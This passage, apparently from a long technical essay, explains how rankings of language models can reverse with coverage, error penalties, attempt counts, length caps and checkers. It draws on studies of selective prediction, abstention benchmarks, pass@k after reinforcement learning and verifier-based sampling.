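*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossing of this kind in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B. The paper compares the original model with versions trained further on HotPotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. One version, RLCR, was rewarded both for correct answers and for stating a confidence close to its real chance of being right. On six other datasets, when each version answered only the tenth of the questions it was most confident about, the original got 59.1% right and RLCR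 got 53.5%. When each answered the half it was most confident about, RLCR was slightly ahead, by 55.3% to 54.9%. This gap is too small to show that RLCR is better there, but the original's lead of nearly six points had clearly gone.

RLCR's training target was calibration, which is separate from the order of the scores, as it is with filters. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which answers to keep.

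Luo and colleagues therefore trained another version, RLSR, on how its answers ranked by confidence. The higher an answer ranked within its training batch, the larger the reward if it was right and the larger the penalty if it was wrong. They then compared confidence on HotPotQA questions that all three trained versions got right or all three got wrong. A version trained only for correct answers was on average 100% confident when right and 98% when wrong. RLCR's averages were 45% and 39%, and RLSR's were 89% and 52%. RLSR was also more accurate than the other versions at 10%, 25% and 50% coverage in all four combinations of training and test data, so an operator would choose it at any coverage in that range.

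A limit on errors can separate models that have similar accuracy when they answer every question. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the three trained versions all got between 57% and 59% right. The researchers then required 75% accuracy on the questions each version chose to answer. The version trained only for correct answers couldn't reach that at any threshold. With thresholds chosen on separate validation questions, RLSR answered 3.0% of the test questions and got 78.9% of them right, while RLCR answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right. These accuracy figures come from only about 38 and 18 answered questions, so the difference between RLSR and RLCR could easily be chance. Both versions also answered too few questions for most uses.

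### A penalty for wrong answers

A user may find it easier to say how sure an answer has to be than to choose a coverage. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that test instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9.

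This penalty makes the instruction worth following. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0. There a wrong answer costs no more than declining, so a model that wants a high score should always guess.

Hypothetical model A gets 60% of questions right and 40% wrong, while hypothetical model B gets 45% right and 5% wrong, and declines the other 50%.

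| t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

A leads below t = 0.30 and B leads above it. The crossing point has a simple meaning. Per hundred questions, A gives 50 more answers than B, with 15 more right and 35 more wrong. The extra answers are therefore worth having only for someone who would accept answers that are right 30% of the time. In general, if one model gets r more questions right and w more wrong than another, they change places at

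t = r/(r + w)

The ranking of the two OpenAI models from the opening section flips at a much lower value. Out of every hundred questions, o4-mini got two more right than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong, so the ranking flips at 2/51, or about 0.04. Only a user who would accept an answer with a 4% chance of being right should prefer o4-mini.

These calculations hold each model's behavior fixed. A never declines, even when a wrong answer loses nine points. Under the proposed rule, the test instructions would include the value of t, and A could adjust to it. Suppose that at t = 0.5 A declined the 40 questions per hundred on which it was least confident, and that it would have gotten 30 of those wrong. It would then get 50 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 0.40, the same as B's. So B's lead at t = 0.5 might come from A's habit of always answering, which a developer could change, or from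 A's confidence scores being no use for choosing what to decline, and the two models' totals don't show which.

### Frontier models on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of factual recall on which models may decline to answer. It covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. At launch, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This is the t = 0.5 case of the rule above. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, reports the result as a net score from −100 to 100.

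It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

The rate's name can be misleading. Opus's 50% means that it guessed wrong on half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but only about a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong. The rate is also a poor basis for ranking models, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

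To find where two models change places, one needs the share of all questions that each got right and wrong. If a is the share right and h the hallucination rate, the share wrong is h(1 − a). The net score is the difference between the two shares, which gives

a = (net score + h)/(1 + h)

with the net score written as a fraction. Carbon's net score was 54, so it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Opus 5.5 scored 48, which means about 65% right and 17% wrong. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis gives both the accuracy, 68%, and the net score, 46, so it got about 22% wrong. The table shows what these three models would score at other values of t if they gave the same answers.

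| Model | Right | Wrong | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 61 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 60 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 57 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

The order at t = 0.25 is the reverse of the order at every higher value in the table. Carbon overtakes Opus at about t = 0.35 (between 0.31 and 0.38, allowing for rounding in the published figures) and Fable at almost the same point. Fable is the better choice for a researcher who checks every answer against a source and so might accept one with a one in four chance of being right, while Carbon is better for anyone who needs answers to be right more often than not. The gaps are only a few points at t = 0.25 but very large at t = 0.75 and above, so wrongly choosing Fable can be a much bigger mistake than wrongly choosing Carbon.

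Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of the four models named above, at 4%, but it was not among the top three by net score. Its net score was therefore at most about 46, which means it got at most about 49% of the questions right. Argon is about ten points less accurate than Carbon, and its low hallucination rate can't make up for that until t reaches about 0.8.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy in this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The value of t at which Astra falls behind Carbon depends heavily on the size of its lead in accuracy. With 68% right and a 59% hallucination rate, Astra would fall behind above t = 0.40. With 72% right and the same hallucination rate, it would stay ahead until about t = 0.53 and would also have the better net score.

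As with the two OpenAI models, these figures give only one point on each model's curve. Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and got 7% of those wrong, while Opus answered about 83% and got 21% of those wrong. Testing whether Opus could match Carbon by declining more often would require either a confidence score for each answer or repeated runs in which the models are told different values of t.

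### Averaging over every coverage

Researchers who do have confidence scores often reduce the whole curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). They rank the answers from most to least confident, compute the selective risk for the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and average the results:

AURC = (1/N)·(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N), where R_k is the share of wrong answers among the k most confident

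A lower AURC is better. In the ten-question example, AURC is 0.248 for X and 0.177 for Y, so Y ranks first even though X gets two more questions right.

X's mistake in second place contributes 0.193 of its 0.248 score. The mistake counts in R₂, where it makes half the answers wrong, and again in every later term. Early mistakes carry relatively more weight in larger tests. Among 1,000 questions, a mistake on the most confident answer adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking.

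In 2024, Traub and colleagues criticized AURC for giving too much weight to a model's most confident mistakes and proposed replacing it with the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). AURC divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions answered so far, while AUGRC divides it by the total number of questions. AUGRC therefore averages the chance that a question is both answered and answered incorrectly. Under this measure, a mistake at the top of the confidence ranking counts about twice as much as one in the middle.

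On the ten questions, AUGRC is 0.14 for X and 0.15 for Y, so it reverses the order that AURC gives. The gap is tiny, but both metrics use the same answers and confidence scores. AUGRC's weighting seems more sensible for an operator who cares about how many false statements reach users. AURC's makes more sense if users judge a system by the share of its answers that are wrong and the system will often run at very low coverage.

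Both measures average over all levels of coverage, so they have the same weakness that AUC has for filters. Luo and colleagues, who used AURC as their training target, acknowledge that a better AURC does not guarantee higher coverage at a given error limit.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

AURC counts a wrong film title and a wrong drug dose as one mistake each. AUGRC can weight mistakes by severity, but somebody has to supply the weights. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supplies them in a test of 15,000 questions. Half the questions have answers, and the other half call for a refusal because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise.

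To set the costs, they showed language models four questions at a time and asked where a wrong answer would do the most harm and where the least. A statistical model turned these choices into a cost L for each question. The costs range from 0.07 to 105, with the median fixed at 2. As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of choice for 1,500 of the questions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, which is reasonable agreement for such a subjective judgment, but individual costs could easily be wrong.

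A correct answer earns one point, and so does refusing a question that has no answer. A wrong answer loses L points. Refusing a question that has an answer loses C points, because the user then has to get help elsewhere. If p is the chance that the model's answer to an answerable question is right, answering is the better choice when

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

With C = 0 and L = t/(1 − t), this becomes p ≥ t, the rule from Kalai and colleagues. Their rule is therefore the special case in which every mistake carries the same penalty and refusing carries none.

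The researchers' summary measure, UtilityAUC, works much like AURC. It keeps the model's k highest-scoring responses, replaces the rest with refusals, computes the average points, then averages over all values of k. It scales the result so that the worst possible system gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Lei and colleagues prove that UtilityAUC and AURC can rank two systems in opposite orders. Their proof uses two systems, S and T, that differ on only two questions, one with a small penalty for a wrong answer and one with a large penalty. Both systems are more confident about the small-penalty question. S gets that question right and the other wrong, while T does the opposite. S does better on AURC because its mistake comes later in the confidence ranking, but T does better on UtilityAUC if the large penalty is large enough. For example, suppose the small-penalty question ranks second out of ten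 and the large-penalty question ranks eighth. If the small penalty is 1 point, T does better on UtilityAUC when the large penalty is more than 5.8 points.

The proof shows that such reversals are possible. The paper doesn't show how common they are, because it reports no AURC figures for real models. It does compare 20 models, with C = 2 and reasoning either off or at its lowest setting. Each model was prompted to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. The table shows five of the models.

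| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it refused | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

GPT-5.6 Sol got more answerable questions right than any other model in the study, yet Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC. One question asked which of four drugs was the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman, with no information except that she had tremors in both hands. Sol chose propranolol, and Gemini refused because the question gave no diagnosis. But Gemini was also too cautious to say when evidence counts as hearsay, a standard legal definition that Sol gave correctly.

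When the researchers split the answerable questions by subject, they found a pattern much closer to a reversal. Sol's readiness to answer helped it in subjects where mistakes are minor on average and hurt it in subjects where they are serious. The subjects differ in more than the seriousness of mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than rescoring the same answers would be.

Lei and colleagues did rescore the same answers for a different kind of tolerance, varying the penalty C for an unnecessary refusal from 0 to 64. Gemini 3.5 Flash was near the top when C was 0 and dropped as C rose, while Sol climbed. The ranking changed only slightly between 0.5 and 4. Clear reordering began at 8 and became substantial from 16. At C = 16, under the formula above, a model should guess on any answerable question whose penalty is below 16, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Few operators would want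 that, so the ranking is fairly stable over the range of C that most would choose.

Half of the test's questions have no answer, which favors cautious models and is probably a far larger share than most services receive. The companies that run these models don't reveal internal probabilities, so the main comparison uses a score of 1 for answering and 0 for refusing. It therefore measures how each model chooses between answering and refusing, not how well it could rank its own answers. In a smaller experiment on 3,000 questions, asking five models to state their confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07, so the simple score leaves out useful information.

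How often a model declines also depends on the prompt and settings, so a ranking of models by how well they decline partly reflects the tester's choices. In another experiment, all four models answered more than 70% of the questions when given no instruction about refusing. The one-line hint used in the main comparison raised their UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13, more than the gap between many of the models. With reasoning turned on, MiMo V2.5 got 74% of answerable questions right, up from 60%, but it refused only 58% of the unanswerable ones, down from 82%, and its UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691. GPT-5.6 Luna also got more answerable questions right and refused fewer unanswerable ones, but its UtilityAUC rose from 0.699 to 0.732.

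### Choosing which cases to send to a reviewer

Declining is useful for safety filters too, because a filter can send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. The operator must choose how many cases to send and how to identify the doubtful ones. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, compared three ways of identifying doubtful cases. They asked seven models that read images and text to label inputs from two datasets as safe or unsafe, which gives 14 pairs of a model and a dataset. They used 15 differently worded prompts for each input.

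The verdict always came from the average of the 15 scores. Only the measure of doubt changed:

- Dispersion is the standard deviation of the 15 scores, so an input is doubtful if rewording the prompt changes its score a lot.
- Entropy is highest when the average score is close to 50%.
- Margin is the same idea applied to one selected prompt.

For each measure, the researchers removed the most doubtful inputs, computed the error rate on the rest, and averaged that rate over a range of coverage levels. The table counts the pairs on which each measure gave the lowest average error.

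| Coverage range | Dispersion | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 100% | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| 90% to 100% | 5 | 9 | 0 |

An operator with enough reviewers for half of the inputs would look at the first row, and one who can send at most a tenth to reviewers would look at the second. Dispersion wins on three more pairs in the narrow range than in the wide one. Because the narrow range lies inside the wide one, a measure that was best at every coverage on a pair would win that pair in both rows. The risk-coverage curves of two measures must therefore cross on at least three of the 14 pairs.

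Still, entropy leads in both rows, so an operator who picked it without knowing the review budget would usually be right. The counts don't show how large each win was. The result here depends more on what is measured on the remaining inputs than on the coverage range. When the three measures are judged by how well calibrated the scores on the remaining inputs are, over the same 90% to 100% range, margin wins on ten pairs, dispersion on four and entropy on none.

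## One attempt against many in coding and mathematics

A model that is unsure of an answer can decline or try again. A programmer who can test generated code needs only one of several attempts to work, while a company that lets a model handle refunds needs it to get every request right. The ranking of two models can reverse between these two uses, or when only the number of attempts changes.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

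Let p be the probability that a model solves a particular problem in one attempt, and let E stand for the average over all problems. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. At k = 1 both equal the average of p. At higher k they also depend on how the successes are spread over the problems, as three invented models show.

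| Model | Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 95% on half of the problems, 0% on the rest | 47.5% | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| V | 80% on three quarters, 0% on the rest | 60.0% | 75.0% | 8.1% |
| W | 40% on every problem | 40.0% | 99.4% | 0.01% |

Each model ranks first on one of the three measures.

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to 1 if p is far below 1/k and close to 0 if p is far above it. So pass@k is roughly the share of problems on which p exceeds 1/k, and the model with fewer problems near p = 0 scores higher. With 256 attempts, a model solves a problem at least once 92% of the time if p is 1%, but only 2.5% of the time if p is 0.01%. By contrast, pass^k depends on how many problems have p near 1. Even at p = 99%, all 256 attempts succeed only 8% of the time.

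*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Testers don't know p, so they draw n attempts at each problem and count the c correct ones. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the standard estimate for one problem is

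pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n without repetition are all wrong. The same reasoning gives C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k. Both estimates are right on average if n is at least k.

Putting the observed success rate c/n directly into the definitions gives biased results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, it gives 67% for pass@5, while the standard estimate is 78%. The shortcut overestimates pass^k. With 8 correct attempts out of 10, it gives 33% for pass^5 instead of 22%. The size of the bias depends on n, and testers don't all use the same n. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a coding benchmark, mentions a study that drew 200 attempts from open models but only 20 from models it reached through a paid interface. The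 shortcut would have put the second group at a disadvantage on pass@k.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

The best-known reversal between one attempt and many involves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard method for teaching models to reason. A model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with their base models on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds.

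The table follows one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training. The figures are for 821 competition-level problems that the researchers kept out of the training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally, but does not teach it to solve new problems. Some rare solutions also disappear. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve.

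Their own figures are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the 821 problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. The differences on MATH500 were about one point or less, and the paper reports no test of whether such gaps could be due to chance.

Most of the replies accepted the crossing but disputed what it meant. Yang (2026) summarizes the debate in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Wen and colleagues argued that the training improves the reasoning that leads to an answer, an improvement that checking only the final answer can miss. Liu and colleagues argued that longer training on more varied subjects does extend what a model can solve.

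The loss at large k may also occur because ordinary training rewards each attempt separately. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded groups of k attempts, giving the whole group credit if any attempt was right. In their experiments, this raised pass@k without lowering pass@1.

### Testing whether two curves really cross

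Yang asked in September 2026 whether the published crossings were real in the first place. The quantity to test is the difference between the two models on the same problems:

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

A crossing means that D(k) is positive at some k and negative at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't establish this, because the claim covers several values of k at once. Estimates at neighboring values of k, such as 50 and 51, also come from the same answers and are almost perfectly correlated, so fifty neighboring points below zero are hardly more evidence than one.

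Yang therefore draws a band that should contain the whole true curve with 95% probability. The method works in four steps:

1. For each problem, compute the difference between the two models at every k, and average over the problems to get the estimated curve.
2. Create 4,000 artificial noise curves. For each one, multiply every problem's deviation from the average by a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution, using the same number for that problem at every k. This preserves the correlation between neighboring values of k.
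3. For each noise curve, record its largest distance from zero at any k, measured in standard errors. Find the distance that 95% of the noise curves stay within.
4. Draw the band that many standard errors above and below the estimated curve.

The data support a crossing if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k. A weaker one-sided test checks only whether the trained model falls behind at any k.

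Yang applied this to nine publicly released models trained by reinforcement learning, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Each answered 1,000 problems, with the usual limits on answer length, between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. All four models from the earlier study visibly crossed their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74, but three failed both tests. The fourth, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, was the only one of the nine to meet the band criterion. Its band fell below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

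Even that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If no model truly crossed, nine independent tests at the 5% level would have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

The tests often had little chance of detecting a crossing, so these failures do not show that the crossings were absent. For one of the nine, ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimated that 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each gave a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size the data suggested. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts per problem. Yang also ran simulations based on another of the nine, a small mathematics model called DeepScaleR-1.5B, comparing two designs that each used about a million answers in total. DeepScaleR's loss was detected 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per problem for each model, but only 49% of the time with 1,000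 problems and 512 attempts.

### How a length limit makes or hides a crossing

Testers cap the length of each answer and normally count an unfinished answer as wrong. Base models tend to write longer or less disciplined reasoning than trained ones, so the cap lowers their scores more. Yang ran DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems with three different caps.

| Cap in tokens | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Crossing |
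|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | visible from k = 27, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | supported, first loss between k = 9 and 33 |

Under the tight cap, the trained model looked better partly because the base model hit the token limit before finishing some answers. In coding tests, a tight cap had the opposite effect. A 2,000-token cap cut off half of the base model's answers and between 61% and 82% of the trained models' answers, and both trained models scored below the base model at every k up to 64. At 8,000 tokens, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, and the evidence did not show them falling behind at larger k. A published pass@k ranking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cap and the share of answers each model failed to finish.

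To avoid these problems, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data or the study's other test sets, and set the cap at 32,000 tokens. Four trained models and their base models each made 128 attempts per problem. At k = 128, a model's score is the share of problems it solved at least once. D(128) is therefore the number of problems only the trained model solved minus the number only the base model solved, with the result divided by 1,060.

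| Trained model | D(1), in points | D(128), in points | Solved only by base | Solved only by trained | First loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 | k = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 | k = 12 to 63 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 | not supported |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 | not supported |

The two smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, lead their base model by 8 to 11 points on one attempt but trail it by about 2 points on 128. The results don't support a loss for the two models with 7 billion parameters. So the reversal that Yue and colleagues described exists, but only in particular models under particular test conditions, and the loss on 128 attempts is much smaller than the gain on one.

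### The problems that a trained model stops solving

Both small models lost 33 problems, about 3% of the set. Yang calls these problems locked, meaning that the base model solved them at least once and the trained model never did. The crossing disappears without them. This has to happen at k = 128, because the trained model solved every remaining problem that the base model solved. In a more informative control experiment, Yang instead removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, without looking at the trained model's results. The crossing remained, so general difficulty doesn't explain the loss.

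On the locked problems, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. The most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of responses, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that were not locked. In half of the cases, it was also the base model's most common mistake. Running out of room and bad formatting don't explain the failures, because more than 99% of responses finished normally with an answer.

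The training can affect equally difficult problems very differently. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Yang found that success rates on hard problems rose on average but collapsed on a small minority. Among problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts, those that the trained model could still solve at all typically had a success rate seven times higher than before. This changes the explanation for the crossing, because if training simply made easy problems easier and hard problems harder, success rates would fall on all the hard ones.

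Some of the locked problems may reflect bad luck, however. A model whose success rate on a problem stayed at 1 in 128 would fail all of its next 128 attempts 37% of the time. But in Yang's repeat test of the 22 problems locked for ProRL in an earlier run with a 16,000-token cap, 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. Giving ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model also did little. It reached the right answer in 2% of attempts when given the first 2,048 tokens and in 17% when given the first 4,096.

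### Measuring up to 4,096 attempts

Released models differ in their base model, training data and length of training, so Yang also trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used a common reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, with different settings. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. Yang tested them on 3,000 new problems, with 256 attempts at every problem and a further 4,096 at the 700 hardest.

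At k = 1, the best-documented GRPO version led the base model by 23 points and the fine-tuned version led it by 12. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model between k = 178 and k = 234 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096, where they trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The fine-tuned version led the base model at every k, and by 24 problems at k = 4,096. GRPO is therefore the better choice for a single attempt, and fine-tuning is better for thousands.

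The evidence for the GRPO losses is weaker than that for the fine-tuned version's lead. Only one of the four crossings met the band criterion, and at k = 4,096 all four bands still included zero. The GRPO versions' answers were much less varied than the base model's, though. Over 256 attempts, the base model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem, compared with about 4 for the GRPO versions and about 9 for the fine-tuned version.

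Yang also tried to predict the results at 4,096 attempts from the first 256. The predictions located the GRPO crossings fairly well, but at k = 4,096 they wrongly put one GRPO version ahead of the base model and the fine-tuned version behind it. A claim about thousands of attempts needs a test with thousands of attempts, because a smaller test can miss large differences between low success rates. For example, success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both usually give zero successes in 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the first gives at least one success 98% of the time and the second 4% of the time.

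These are all small open models, tested mainly on mathematics, and the controlled training runs were short. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether today's largest models similarly lose the ability to solve some problems.

### When a checker has to pick the answer

pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. In practice something has to choose, such as a set of software tests, a vote among the answers or another language model. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made up to 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem, at least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems, but picking the most common answer gave the right one on only about 43%.

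Iyengar's October 2026 paper gives an exact formula for a checker that accepts or rejects each attempt. Let TPR be the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong ones. A single attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = TPR·p, and it is accepted at all with probability s = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p). If the system makes N attempts and submits a random one of those accepted, it succeeds with probability

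S(N) = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. The probability of success can therefore never exceed a/s. With one attempt, it is S(1) = TPR·p, so the TPR is the only one of the checker's two rates that matters. As the number of attempts grows without limit, the odds of success approach (TPR/FPR)·p/(1 − p), which depend on the checker only through the ratio of its two rates.

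Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. A strict checker accepts 40% of correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones, and a lenient checker accepts 90% and 10%.

| Attempts | Success with strict checker | Success with lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 28% | 48% |
| 16 | 70% | 69% |
| 64 | 91% | 69% |

The lenient checker is better for up to 15 attempts, and the strict one is better from 16 onward. With one attempt, using no checker is better than using either, at 20%.

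Iyengar found the same pattern in coding agents that fix reported faults in real software. A language model acted as a checker and scored each proposed fix. When the agent had one attempt, accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good fixes and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Tuned on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, it came within 0.33 points of the best choice in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.6 points short.

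*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways of using a checker that scores attempts. One draws attempts until one scores above a threshold, and the other draws N attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. The paper proves that, for any one problem, the final accuracy depends only on p and the checker's ROC curve.

With the second method, going from one attempt to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2·AUC − 1), so AUC is the right measure for ranking checkers at N = 2. As N grows, accuracy approaches m·p/(m·p + 1 − p), where m is the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left corner. In that limit, only the checker's behavior at very low false positive rates matters. Both methods approach the same limit, but drawing until acceptance takes fewer attempts to get close to it if the ROC curve is concave.

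The ranking of the binormal filters A and B from the section on detectors, whose ROC curves cross, also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose they check answers from a model with p = 20%, and the system draws until one is accepted, which takes 1/s attempts on average. With thresholds that give an average of about 2.4 attempts, A delivers a correct answer 43% of the time and B 41%. With about 12.5 attempts, A delivers one 69% of the time and B 90%. The ranking flips at 3.6 attempts, which corresponds to the FPR of 15.9% where the ROC curves cross. A larger attempt budget lets the operator use a stricter threshold, so it affects the ranking in the same way as a lower tolerated FPR.

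Dorner and colleagues showed an outright reversal of this kind only with artificial data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, real checkers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave the same accuracy with few attempts but clearly different accuracy with more. They also proved that results with few attempts generally can't predict results with many, because each depends on a different part of the ROC curve.

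Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyze the same procedure of drawing answers until the checker accepts one. If there is no limit on how far the output may depart from the model's usual answers, their result implies that checking adds p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)/s to the accuracy of a single attempt. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often therefore adds nothing, however many attempts it checks.

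Asking more checkers doesn't always help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data from MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by less than 3%, and overall success barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success at 64 attempts by 4.8 points.

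A checker's error rates can also depend on the model it checks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 1.5% of faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. An operator who upgrades the model may therefore need to measure these rates again, even if the tests haven't changed.

### Choosing the measure for the claim

pass@k fits claims about what a model can do at all. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve some kind of problem should not conclude that it can't after one failure. The claim needs a stated k, though, because a large enough number of random guesses solves anything. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. Yue and colleagues removed such questions from their image tests. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that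 each model solved. At least one valid solution turned up for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model, so lucky guesses don't explain their result there.

When a product makes several attempts and submits one, the right measure is its success rate with the checker it will use. That rate can be no higher than pass@k, and with a poor checker it can be far lower.

pass^k fits claims about dependable service. A model that handles a request correctly 99% of the time gets through 100 such requests without a mistake only 37% of the time. The studies of reinforcement learning don't report pass^k, but Yue and colleagues plot how success rates are distributed over problems. Training increased the number of problems that the model solves almost every time and the number that it never solves. A higher share of near-certain successes raises pass^k at large k, so the training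 that costs a model some of its rare successes probably makes it more dependable on the problems it can already solve.

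## Rare harmful outputs when attempts and users multiply

The formula for pass@k also works for failures, with p as the chance that a single try gives a harmful answer. More tries make a model look worse, and which of two models ranks as safer again depends on how their failures are spread over the requests.

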